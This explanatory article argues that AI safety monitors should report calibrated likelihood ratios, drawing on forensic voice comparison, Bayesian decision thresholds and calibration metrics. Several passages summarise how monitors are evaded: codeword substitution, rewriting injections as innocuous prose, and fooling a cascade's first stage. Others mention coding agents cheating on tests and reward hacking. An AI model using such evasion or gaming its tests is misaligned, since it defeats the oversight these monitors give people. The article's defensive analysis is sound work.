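# Reporting AI safety monitor verdicts as calibrated evidence under distribution shift

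## What does a safety monitor report, and why compare it with voice evidence?

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations for misuse by people or misbehaviour by the model. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network, or a coding agent might cheat on the tests its code has to pass. Developers run monitors because they cannot yet train a model to refuse every harmful request, and because a capable model working on its own may do things that nobody asked for. The monitor gives each case a numerical score, and a person or software acts on it.

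People tend to read that number as confidence, taking a score of 0.02 to mean that the input is almost certainly harmless. Biswas (2026) points out in *Confidently Wrong* that this reading assumes a low score goes with a low chance of an attack, and that developers rarely measure this directly. Public benchmarks mostly test a monitor on data much like its training data, and real traffic differs from both. Forensic voice comparison, which helps courts decide who is speaking on a recording, has faced the same problem for longer, because police recordings seldom resemble those used to develop the system that analyses them.

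### Kinds of monitor

The easiest design to picture is a guard classifier, a separate model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The three guards that Biswas tests, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta, sit in front of an application and estimate the probability that a text contains a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or other document to redirect the model that processes it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are larger-scale guards, trained on synthetic examples that Anthropic's own models write to fit a "constitution" of permitted and restricted content. Such a guard is expensive because a second model has to process the same text as the first. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude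 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost.

A probe avoids most of that computation. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so the main model has already done most of the computation. The better probes that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. They also tried a design between the two, retraining only the main model's last layer, and it roughly matched a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Probes can also be used to detect misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect when a model is earning its reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

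A language model can also serve as judge. The developer gives it a transcript and a prompt that describes the harm, and the prompt determines the form of the verdict. The judge prompt in *ForeSight* (2026) allows only two replies, 0 for safe or 1 for harmful, so borderline and flagrant harm get the same label. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) instead answers many questions about a transcript in one call and attaches a calibrated probability to each answer.

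Large developers combine these designs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for the company's internal traffic (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation), followed by a human response.

### From score to action

Suppose a user pastes a program into Gemini, Google's language model, and asks how to take control of any server that runs it. The user might be a criminal or the engineer who has to fix the security flaw. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose to work on cyber misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* partly because harmful prompts in that area look so much like ordinary defensive ones.

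The simplest probe they consider multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, adds up the products and averages the results over all the tokens. Then it adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $s$ is the score. The monitor flags the prompt if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and lets it through otherwise.

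Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold $\tau$ by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on a separate set of prompts, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Biswas sets $\tau$ so that 99% of harmless test prompts score below it. Both methods set a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Someone who sees just the flag learns only whether the score was above or below $\tau$.

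Two thresholds preserve a little more information than one. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, prompts pass if the probe scores them below the lower threshold and are flagged if it scores them above the upper one. A prompted language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic whose first stage used little compute and flagged about one exchange in ten. A flag sent the exchange to a classifier that used more compute instead of triggering a refusal, so it was very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

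The consequences of a flag vary just as much. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes on live traffic, separates inline probes, which can abort a reply, from asynchronous ones. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess a flagged conversation in context, and the company may revoke the user's access. The same score could lead to an aborted reply, which delays an innocent engineer by a minute or two, or to a lost account, which is much more harmful.

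### Errors, ranking and calibration

The table below sorts 1,000 invented prompts into three bands by score.

| Score band | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful share of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 18 | 80% |
| Middle | 20 | 72 | 22% |
| Low | 10 | 810 | 1% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If only the high band raises a flag, the monitor flags 18 of the 900 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 2%. It misses 30 of the 100 harmful ones, a miss rate of 30% (many papers call this the false-negative rate). Lowering the threshold to include the middle band changes both rates to 10%, which trades misses for false alarms without improving the monitor itself.

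AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank cases, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. In the table, the harmful prompt scores higher in 86.6% of pairs and ties in 12%, so the AUROC is 0.926. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

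A company with millions of harmless users can tolerate only a very low false-positive rate, and a monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at such rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measure the area under the curve only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The final system built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. This share of all traffic approximates the false-positive rate only if hardly any of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

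Suppose two monitors score the same 1,000 prompts. Monitor A reports 0.80 for every prompt in the high band, 0.22 in the middle band and 0.01 in the low band, while Monitor B reports 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40. Both rank the prompts in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.926 and, with suitable thresholds, raise identical flags. Their discrimination is therefore the same, but they differ in calibration, which is how closely the reported probabilities match how often the prompts are actually harmful. About one in a hundred of the prompts that B scores at 0.40 is harmful. A team that needs only flags can use B just as well as A, but a reviewer who takes B's 0.40 at face value and suspends the account will be wrong about 99 times in 100.

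Writers on monitors often use "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold that hits a target rate of flags or errors, which causes some confusion here. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses the word this way, and finds that calibrating a single threshold is a simple and effective way to get statistical guarantees in deployment. Such a threshold could work well for Monitor B even though B's score of 0.40 does not mean a 40% probability.

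### When the traffic changes

All these figures apply only to the 1,000 prompts used to calculate them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. It takes several forms, which make different figures unreliable.

Inputs can change without becoming any more or less harmful. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail to generalise to long ones. For a probe that averages over tokens, this is partly because a longer prompt dilutes the harmful text. Fifty tokens of harmful instructions make up a tenth of a 500-token prompt but only a thousandth of a 50,000-token one, so the score drops even though the request is just as harmful. Training on long prompts would help, but the researchers estimate that it would increase the training cost more than tenfold.

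The base rate, the share of cases that are harmful, may change. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used roughly 70,000 training prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons, but they assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. If every count of harmless prompts in the table were 100 times larger and the harmful counts stayed the same, the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the AUROC would not change. But the high band would hold 70 harmful prompts and 1,800 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of its prompts would be harmful, and Monitor A would still report 0.80 for each of them.

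The relation between input and label may also change, so that the same text should receive a different verdict. A new policy can cause this immediately. Anthropic's constitution for its early classifiers restricted teaching the model novel ciphers, and if the company dropped that rule, some prompts would change from harmful to harmless. Users can also change what words mean. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that attackers told models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that processed only the model's output. Anthropic responded with a classifier that processes the prompt and reply together. Paid testers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt, although the comparison is based on 13 discoveries in the old system and 2 in the new one.

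An adversary can cause any of these shifts deliberately. Ordinary drift in traffic may push scores up or down, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that the monitor wrongly scores as harmless. Biswas built a program that rewrote genuine injections as innocuous prose without access to the detectors' internals, and it drove their miss rate close to one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that an attacker can also bypass the stronger model in a cascade by getting the low-compute first stage to score a prompt as safe with high confidence. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt. A miss rate measured on last month's attacks is therefore better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve than as a forecast.

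### Forensic voice comparison

Courts sometimes have to decide whose voice is on a recording. Say the police have intercepted a call in which somebody arranges a drug shipment. The prosecution says the speaker is the defendant, and the defence says it is someone else. These two claims are the propositions. A forensic practitioner compares the questioned recording (the call) with a known recording, perhaps the defendant's police interview. *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes the practitioner's task as helping the court decide between the propositions.

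Differences between the recordings make the comparison difficult. The call may contain a few seconds of speech over traffic noise, and the mobile network and file compression will each have distorted it. The interview has different defects. These mismatches can make two recordings of one person seem less similar than they should, or hide a real difference between two speakers.

Some forensic practitioners compare voices by listening and others by measuring vowels, but the method most similar to an AI monitor is the automatic system. It typically measures the speech spectrum a hundred times a second, summarises each measurement in about 14 numbers (plus their rates of change) and passes them to a statistical model, which produces a score. The score reflects how similar the two voices are and how typical their shared features are of speakers in general. Its absolute value, Morrison and Enzinger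 write, is "not interpretable". A bank's telephone system can still use the score, because it only has to compare it with a threshold to decide whether to let the caller in. A court, however, needs to know how strong the evidence is. The practitioner therefore converts the score into a likelihood ratio, which expresses how many times more probable the evidence is under one proposition than under the other, and selects data relevant to the case for training and testing the system. Forensic voice comparison has used calibration of this kind since about 2007.

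In the 1960s and 1970s, some advocates of "voiceprints", which experts compared by eye, made unsubstantiated claims of near-perfect performance, and the term fell into disrepute. Calibrated systems are still far from universal. Of the 44 law-enforcement agencies with speaker-recognition capabilities in a 2016 INTERPOL survey, 20 used automatic systems under human supervision, while 25 used subjective judgement based on listening and acoustic measurement (some did both). Monitoring might borrow the best practice in forensic voice comparison, which is better than the field's typical practice.

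### How far the correspondence goes

Most AI monitors work like the bank's telephone system, but people read their scores as a court would read an expert's report. This is the main reason to compare monitors with voice evidence, though the two are also similar in many other ways.

| Voice comparison | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Questioned recording | Prompt, reply or transcript in question |
| Same speaker or different speakers | Harmful or harmless |
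| Channel, noise, length of recording | Transcript format, length, number of turns |
| Speaker population | User population |
| Court | Safety team, or whoever acts on the verdict |

A telephone channel changes a voice score even though it has nothing to do with who spoke. Similarly, the length of a prompt changes a probe's score even though it has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful. The population matters in both fields because a score is weaker evidence when innocent cases often produce it. For example, a voice match is weaker evidence if everyone who might have made the call has the same accent. A prompt full of exploit code would be unusual among the general public but common on a service for security engineers.

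Safety monitoring also differs from forensic voice comparison in several ways. A monitor compares a prompt with a whole category of harm, learned from examples, rather than with a known recording of one suspect. Who spoke is a matter of fact, but what counts as harmful depends partly on a policy that the developer can rewrite. A forensic practitioner selects data for a single case and supervises the analysis, which nobody could do for every message to a popular chatbot. An attacker can assume that a monitor is running and try again if an attempt fails, whereas the speaker on an intercepted call may not know that anyone is recording.

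The two literatures have developed mostly apart. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Xu, 2026) connects forensics and language models in the opposite direction, using a language model to help find evidence in a 13 GB copy of a device's data. No published work seems to apply the methods of voice comparison to safety monitors, so the case for borrowing them rests on analogy. The analogy is strongest for the arithmetic, since a formula that converts scores into likelihood ratios works the same way for voices and prompts. It is weakest against attackers who adapt, because calibration data from before an attack may reveal very little about inputs designed to escape the monitor.

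## Should a verdict be a flag, a probability or a likelihood ratio?

A monitor's flag combines the strength of the evidence, an estimate of how common misuse is, and a judgement about how bad mistakes would be. A probability leaves out the judgement about mistakes, and a likelihood ratio also leaves out the estimate of how common misuse is, so the ratio expresses only what the monitor's score adds to what the reader already knew. Separating these parts algebraically shows who in an AI company would have to supply each one.

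### How evidence changes the odds

Lund and Iyer, two critics of the likelihood ratio (LR), give a simple example of one in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). One urn holds 99 red balls and 1 green, and another holds 99 green and 1 red. Suppose someone secretly picks an urn and draws a red ball. The chance of drawing red is 99% from the first urn and 1% from the second, so the LR in favour of the first urn is 99. But if the person picks the first urn only once in 10,000 tries, the red ball probably came from the second urn, because nearly all draws come from it.

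To apply this to a monitor, let $H_1$ be the proposition that a prompt is misuse, $H_2$ the proposition that it is harmless, and $E$ the score. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each proposition in light of the score:

$$P(H_1\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(E)},\qquad P(H_2\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_2)\,P(H_2)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(E)$ and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

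$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

A likelihood ratio (LR) above 1 raises the odds of misuse, an LR below 1 lowers them, and an LR of 1 leaves them unchanged. Many systems output the log of the LR because it can be added to the log odds, instead of multiplying the odds by the LR.

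Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and its scores are well calibrated on such data, so 99% of prompts that score 0.99 are harmful. The prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 0.99/0.01, or 99, so the likelihood ratio is also 99. If 1 in 10,000 prompts in real traffic is harmful, the prior odds are 1/9,999, and the posterior odds for a prompt that scores 0.99 are 99/9,999, or 1/101. The probability that this prompt is harmful is just under 1%.

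If the calibration data are not balanced, the likelihood ratio is the odds implied by the score divided by the odds of misuse in those data. This conversion corrects only for a change in the base rate. It assumes that harmful and harmless prompts each still produce the same distribution of scores as in the calibration data.

A flag also has an LR, which is the share of harmful prompts it catches divided by its false-positive rate. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented prompts, the high band held 70% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, which gives an LR of 35. If harmless prompts become 100 times as common, the LR stays at 35, but the share of flagged prompts that are harmful falls from 80% to below 4%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, even a monitor that catches every harmful prompt needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% for half its flags to be correct.

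### Who supplies the prior odds?

Morrison and Enzinger illustrate the division of labour between court and practitioner with a crime on an island of 101 people. Before any evidence, the odds that the defendant is the speaker on a recording are 1/100. A voice comparison with an LR of 5 raises them to 1/20. If the court has already heard that the speaker is male, and that half of the other islanders are male, the comparison raises the odds from 1/50 to 1/10. The practitioner reports the same LR in both cases.

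To report a probability, a practitioner needs prior odds, which courts do not provide. If practitioners invent them, two who obtain identical results from the recordings may report different probabilities. If they base them on the other evidence in the case, the court risks counting that evidence twice, once directly and once as part of the expert's probability. An expert could disclose the prior, but Morrison and Enzinger point out that reporting the likelihood ratio would then be simpler.

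A flat "identification" is worse, because it amounts to a probability of 100%, or infinite odds, which no alibi could reduce. Yet half of the 44 agencies in the INTERPOL survey reported identifications, exclusions or inconclusive results, while 18 used LRs in numbers or words. The European guideline summarised in an overview by NIST, the US standards institute, calls for an assessment of the findings and no opinion on the propositions themselves.

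The people who build a monitor could estimate the base rate too, but keeping the prior separate is more practical when the base rate varies between deployments. One monitor might serve a consumer chatbot, a security firm and the developer's own coding agents. The same problem arises in speaker verification, which banks use to check callers. In *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021) prefer log likelihood ratios because the prior can vary widely between training and a system's various applications.

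The team that runs each service is the natural choice to set the prior. It can have people label a random sample of traffic, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 prompts will contain about one case of misuse, so the estimate will be rough. It can also adjust the prior for what it knows about an account. If 1 in 100 prompts from accounts with earlier violations is misuse, an LR of 99 gives a prompt from such an account a 50% probability of being misuse, compared with about 1% at the overall base rate. But the team has to know what the monitor takes as input, because if the score already reflects the account's history, adding that history to the prior counts it twice.

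### When is the evidence strong enough to act on?

Suppose that acting on a harmless prompt costs $C_{\text{FA}}$ (a false alarm), that failing to act on a harmful one costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has the lower expected cost when $P(H_1\mid E)\,C_{\text{miss}}$ exceeds $P(H_2\mid E)\,C_{\text{FA}}$, which means that the posterior odds exceed $C_{\text{FA}}/C_{\text{miss}}$. Replacing the posterior odds with the prior odds times the LR, and taking logs, gives the rule that Ferrer and colleagues use:

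$$\text{act if}\quad \log \text{LR} > \log\frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}-\log(\text{prior odds})$$

For a well-calibrated system, the threshold depends only on the prior and how bad each type of error is, so nobody has to search for it again on each new dataset.

Take the prompt with an LR of 99, and suppose ignoring a harmful prompt costs the company and the victims \$5,000 on average. Reviewing a harmless prompt costs \$5 of staff time, and wrongly blocking an engineer's account costs \$500. The rounded thresholds are as follows.

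| Action | False alarm costs | LR needed if 1 prompt in 10,000 is misuse | LR needed if 1 in 100 is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | \$5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Block the account | \$500 | 1,000 | 10 |

At the lower base rate, the prompt should go to a reviewer and the account should stay open. Ignoring the prompt has an expected cost of about \$49 (just under 1% of \$5,000), which is more than the price of a review but far less than the expected cost of a block, about \$495. If an attack campaign raises the base rate to 1 in 100, the same LR justifies a block. The average prompt then carries an expected loss of \$50, so the review threshold falls low enough to include even mildly reassuring prompts. A team without enough reviewers for that would have to put a higher price on each review.

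The rule compares one action with doing nothing. A team that can choose between review and blocking should compare the expected costs of all its options. If a review comes after the model has replied and prevents only half of the loss, the threshold for review rises from 10 to about 20. The threshold for blocking rises from 1,000 to about 2,000, because blocking must now have a lower expected cost than review.

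Whoever sets the threshold for a flag fixes both the prior and the relative weight of false alarms and misses, perhaps without writing either down. Someone who receives only the flag cannot adjust them when the base rate changes or when a second team wants to use the same monitor for a harsher penalty.

### Misuse as opposed to what?

Every LR compares two propositions, and its value depends on both. Suppose a monitor scores a transcript of the earlier request for a way to take control of a server, and 60% of misuse transcripts get a similar score, along with 30% of transcripts from legitimate security research and 0.1% of ordinary chats. The LR is then 600 for misuse against ordinary chat, but only 2 for misuse against security research. Both are correct, but a reviewer deciding whether the user is a criminal or a security engineer needs the LR of 2, because 600 would greatly overstate the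 evidence for misuse.

Harmless traffic usually contains both kinds of transcript, so the denominator has to be a weighted average:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{misuse})}{\sum_j w_j\,P(E\mid \text{harmless type } j)}$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of harmless traffic of type $j$. On a general chatbot where 1% of harmless transcripts are security research and the rest are ordinary chat, the LR is about 150. On a platform where 90% are security research, it is about 2.2. The LR therefore excludes the base rate of misuse but still depends on other base rates, a point Lund and Iyer stress. The numerator is implicitly a similar average over types of misuse.

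Forensic scientists call the group used to calculate the likelihood ratio's denominator the relevant population. In voice cases they usually define it by undisputed features, such as the speaker's sex, language and broad accent, and Morrison and Enzinger insist that practitioners tell the court which population they chose. They also describe the effect of using data from the wrong population. Suppose two recordings both contain a male voice with an average pitch of about 120 Hz, which is ordinary for a man, but the practitioner's sample consists of women. Hardly any of the women have such a low voice, so the match looks like strong evidence even though it is nearly worthless. A company makes the same mistake if it tests its monitor against everyday chat and then sells it to security firms.

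### Similarity and typicality

In the pitch example, two recordings at 70 Hz are as alike as two at 120 Hz, but the match at 70 Hz is much stronger evidence because few men speak at that pitch. An LR therefore has to account for both similarity (how well the evidence fits the suspect) and typicality (how often it would turn up in the relevant population).

Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, tested how much this matters by simulating a population for which the true likelihood ratios (LRs) were known. Measurements across the population centred on 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. One simulated suspect's measurements centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 1. An offender's measurement of 4 therefore has an LR of about 1.5 in favour of the suspect being the source, while a measurement of 0 has an LR of about 0.3, which is evidence against it. Both measurements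 are 2 units from the suspect's average, so a score based only on that difference is the same for both. Such scores performed poorly in Morrison's tests. Scores that combined similarity to the suspect with typicality in the population came reasonably close to the true LRs when they were converted by a suitable method.

A filter that scores prompts only by their similarity to known attacks may give a high score to a request for help securing a server, even though thousands of system administrators make similar requests. Classifiers trained on both harmful and harmless examples should do better here, since they learn what separates the two groups. However, what they treat as typical of harmless prompts depends on which harmless examples the developer collected.

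Calibrating a score afterwards has a drawback, which Vergeer (2026) describes in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*. The score replaces the original measurements as the evidence, so the result is no longer similarity divided by typicality in the strict sense. Vergeer tried to avoid this by modelling measurements of 1,053 glass panels directly. The new model improved on comparable direct models by a factor of about 4.5 on Cllr, an average penalty for misleading LRs, but a state-of-the-art system that gives up the strict interpretation still did 1.5 times better. Language-model activations have far more dimensions than the 18 chemical measurements in the glass data, so developers of monitors will probably have to give up the strict interpretation too. Their LRs will describe how often a score occurs in misuse and in harmless traffic, but will give little information about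 which features of a transcript produced it.

### Misreading the number

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an LR of 99 leaves the odds at 101 to 1 against misuse. A reviewer who sees that LR may instead conclude that misuse is 99 times more probable than innocence. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the evidence, and so ignores the prior odds. Reviewers can misread false-positive rates in the same way. If 1% of harmless prompts score above some value, a prompt above that value is not necessarily 99% likely to be harmful.

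It is unclear how often people make this mistake. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers on how people without forensic training understand such evidence. In one experiment, participants gave their odds before and after watching an expert testify, and 17% of them answered as the fallacy predicts (13% if the expert had explained what an LR means). In another study, 93% of participants who had been given numerical LRs failed to spot the error in a written statement of the fallacy. The reviewers suspect that many of them agreed with the statement just because it looked like the testimony.

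The opposite error is to dismiss weak evidence or even count it for the other side. In one experiment in the review, 64% of participants who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a proposition treated it as evidence against that proposition, compared with 13% of those who received a number instead.

A monitor with a single threshold discards evidence that falls below it. In the invented table, a middle-band result has an LR of 2.5, which is too low for a flag but still raises the probability of misuse. Four such results would have a combined LR of about 39, slightly more than the 35 for one high-band flag, as long as they are conditionally independent.

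### Combining several monitors

That condition often fails when two monitors examine the same transcript. The LR for both results together is

$$\text{LR}_{1,2}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H_1)}{P(E_1\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,H_2)}$$

The second fraction equals the second monitor's ordinary LR if the two results are independent among harmful prompts and also independent among harmless ones. Any two useful monitors will tend to agree across traffic as a whole, because harmful prompts raise both scores. This agreement is not a problem unless the monitors also tend to make the same mistakes.

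Suppose a probe and a language-model judge each flag 70% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, so that each flag has an LR of 35. If their errors are independent, two flags have a combined LR of 1,225, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the probability of misuse is about 11%. But their errors may be correlated, for example because both react to exploit code. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the harmful prompts that the probe has flagged and half of the harmless ones. Its flag then multiplies the LR by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the combined LR is 56 and the probability of misuse is about 0.6%. Multiplying the two published LRs would overstate the evidence more than twentyfold.

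The remedy is to calibrate the monitors together, either by counting how often each combination of results occurs among labelled harmful and harmless prompts, or by fitting one statistical model to both scores. In a cascade, where the second monitor receives only the prompts that the first one flags, the developer has to measure the second monitor's error rates on those prompts rather than on ordinary traffic. Repeated prompts from one user cause a similar problem. If an engineer asks the same innocent question ten times, the ten verdicts are not independent evidence of harm.

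### Objections to reporting likelihood ratios

Operators need a probability to act on, which is the most practical objection to reporting an LR, and the legal reasons for withholding the probability do not apply inside a company. But the monitor can still report a calibrated LR, because software can multiply it by the prior odds from the latest base rate to get the posterior odds at the moment of decision. The surrounding system can then show the reviewer a probability next to the prior used to compute it. If the company stored only the probability, it would have to recover the LR every time the traffic changed, and could not do so if nobody had recorded the old prior.

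Lund and Iyer object that Bayesian decision theory tells one person how to update their own beliefs, and that nothing in it entitles a juror to replace their own LR with an expert's. The expert's number depends on choices that other competent people might make differently. In a teaching example, Morrison and Enzinger use a single set of simulated recordings to estimate an LR for a voice with an average pitch of 99 Hz. The LR is 5.45 when they sort the pitches into bands 10 Hz wide, 3.57 with 5 Hz bands, 3.00 with 1 Hz bands, and 3.12 when they fit bell curves instead.

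Lund and Iyer want experts to list possible sets of assumptions from the loosest to the strictest (a "lattice"), then report the full range of LRs that each set allows (an "uncertainty pyramid"). They tried this on fingerprint-matching software with 10,000 simulated fingers. In 100,000 comparisons between different fingers, no score exceeded 36. For a score of 37, the data set a lower bound on the LR but no upper bound, so any single figure would have depended heavily on the analyst's choice of curve. The same problem arises when a monitor gives a prompt a higher score than any harmless test prompt received.

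Eleven authors, most of them forensic scientists and statisticians, replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018). They call the objection a straw man because, they write, nobody has ever recommended that jurors adopt an expert's LR without question. The expert explains the data and assumptions, lawyers challenge them, and the jury accepts, rejects or adapts the number. Gittelson and colleagues also consider it ordinary good practice to analyse how the result varies with the assumptions, and complain that Lund and Iyer expect a perfection from LRs that nobody expects from a flat "identification".

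This is a fairly convincing defence of LRs in court, but it does not transfer well to monitoring. Software that multiplies a monitor's LR by a prior and blocks the account does so without any cross-examination, and it makes exactly the substitution that Gittelson and colleagues agree is indefensible. Somebody has to challenge the LR before deployment, as a lawyer would in court, while it is still possible to ask which harmless population the developer used and how far the LR changes under another reasonable model.

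The defenders also disagree about what an LR is. For Gittelson and colleagues, it describes the expert's state of knowledge and has no true value to match. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities. It argues that once the practitioner has fixed the propositions, the population and the type of measurement, the LR has a true but unknown value, which the practitioner estimates from samples and should report with its precision. The second view suits monitors better, since a developer can collect more labelled prompts and check whether a given score is 99 times more common in misuse. The developer must still use judgement to choose the propositions and the population, and the LRs of 600 and 2 differed because of those choices.

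Readers may misjudge LRs even when the number is sound. Morrison and colleagues compared the odds participants gave before and after hearing the evidence, which shows the LR they used in practice. Participants given an LR of 1 million often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten. Explaining what LRs mean barely helped: 7 of 232 participants who heard an explanation updated correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear one. These counts exclude participants who started with even odds, because mistaking the LR for the final odds would also have given them the right answer. Verbal statements of support and random-match probabilities (the chance that a stranger would match) did no better on this measure, so the findings don't favor those formats over LRs.

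These experimental results are a reason to have software multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A report of "about 1 in 100, if 1 prompt in 10,000 is misuse" spares reviewers the updating they would have to do themselves if they were given only the ratio, "99". Whether reviewers would understand the longer version better is an open question, because the experiments tested students, members of the public, jurors and criminal-justice professionals, not safety teams working through a queue of transcripts.

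## How is calibration measured?

Software that multiplies a monitor's likelihood ratio (LR) by the prior odds will make bad decisions if the LR is wrong, so someone has to check the LRs against labelled cases. Calibration is a property of many reports together, so a single case can't show whether a monitor is calibrated. For example, a monitor may be right to report a 20% probability of misuse even if the prompt turns out to be harmless. Researchers disagree about how to quantify calibration.

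### Perfect calibration

A monitor that reports probabilities is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability $q$ it reports, a fraction $q$ of the prompts given that probability are harmful. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that this definition refers to a particular distribution of cases, so a classifier can be calibrated for one distribution and miscalibrated for another. Calibration is also a weak requirement. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented prompts, 10% were harmful, so a monitor that reported 0.10 for every prompt would be perfectly calibrated but could not help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

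For LRs the condition has a pithy form, which van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) derive in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*: "the LR of the LR is the LR". If $r$ is the reported LR, then

$$r=\frac{P(r\mid H_1)}{P(r\mid H_2)}$$

A reported LR of 35 should appear 35 times as often among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. For the three bands in the invented table, the correct LRs are 35, 2.5 and about 0.11.

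It follows that the average LR among harmless cases must be exactly 1. These LRs meet that condition, since weighting each by its band's share of the harmless prompts gives 0.02 × 35 + 0.08 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.11, which is 1 before rounding. Monitor B is far from meeting it. Its probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40 correspond to LRs of 891, 81 and 6, which average about 30 over the harmless prompts. However, Morrison (2021) reports in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* that calibration measures built on such averages did not perform as desired in an earlier simulation study. One likely reason is that rare, enormous LRs can dominate the average.

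Van Leeuwen and Brümmer concede that their definition is not a practical recipe. It leaves open how to estimate the two probabilities from a limited set of cases and how to score any difference between the two sides of the equation.

### Shift and scale

Miscalibrated LRs have two basic faults. A shift makes all the log LRs too high or too low, while a scale fault puts them all too far from zero or too close to it. A simulated example from Morrison has both. Pairs of samples from different sources get scores that average 3, pairs from the same source get scores that average 6, and both sets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If someone read these scores as natural log LRs, the typical values would be LRs of 20 and 403, so even an ordinary pair from different sources would count as evidence of a common source. The correct log LR for a score $x$ is

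$$\log \text{LR}=\frac{\mu_s-\mu_d}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_s+\mu_d}{2}\right)=3\,(x-4.5)$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_d$ are the two averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Subtracting 4.5 removes the shift, and multiplying by 3 corrects the scale. The typical LRs become 1/90 and 90.

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends checking for miscalibration on a Tippett plot, whose horizontal axis is the log likelihood ratio (log LR). One curve rises to the right and gives the share of true cases (same speaker, or harmful prompt) with a log LR at or below each value. The other rises to the left and gives the share of false cases with a log LR at or above each value. If the log LRs are all shifted in one direction, both curves move sideways and cross well away from zero. If the log LRs are too close to zero, the curves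 are too steep, and if they are too far from zero, the curves are too flat.

Steep curves can be appropriate, because a weak system should give LRs close to 1. The height at which the curves cross helps distinguish a weak system from one that understates its evidence. This height is the equal error rate, where the miss rate equals the false-positive rate, and shifting or scaling the log LRs does not change it. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that if calibrated log LRs follow a normal distribution for false cases, they must also do so for true cases, with the same variance and a mean of equal size but opposite sign. The equal error rate then determines both distributions. For example, a system whose curves cross at 6.7% should give a typical true case an LR of about 90. If its typical LR is 3, it is understating its evidence.

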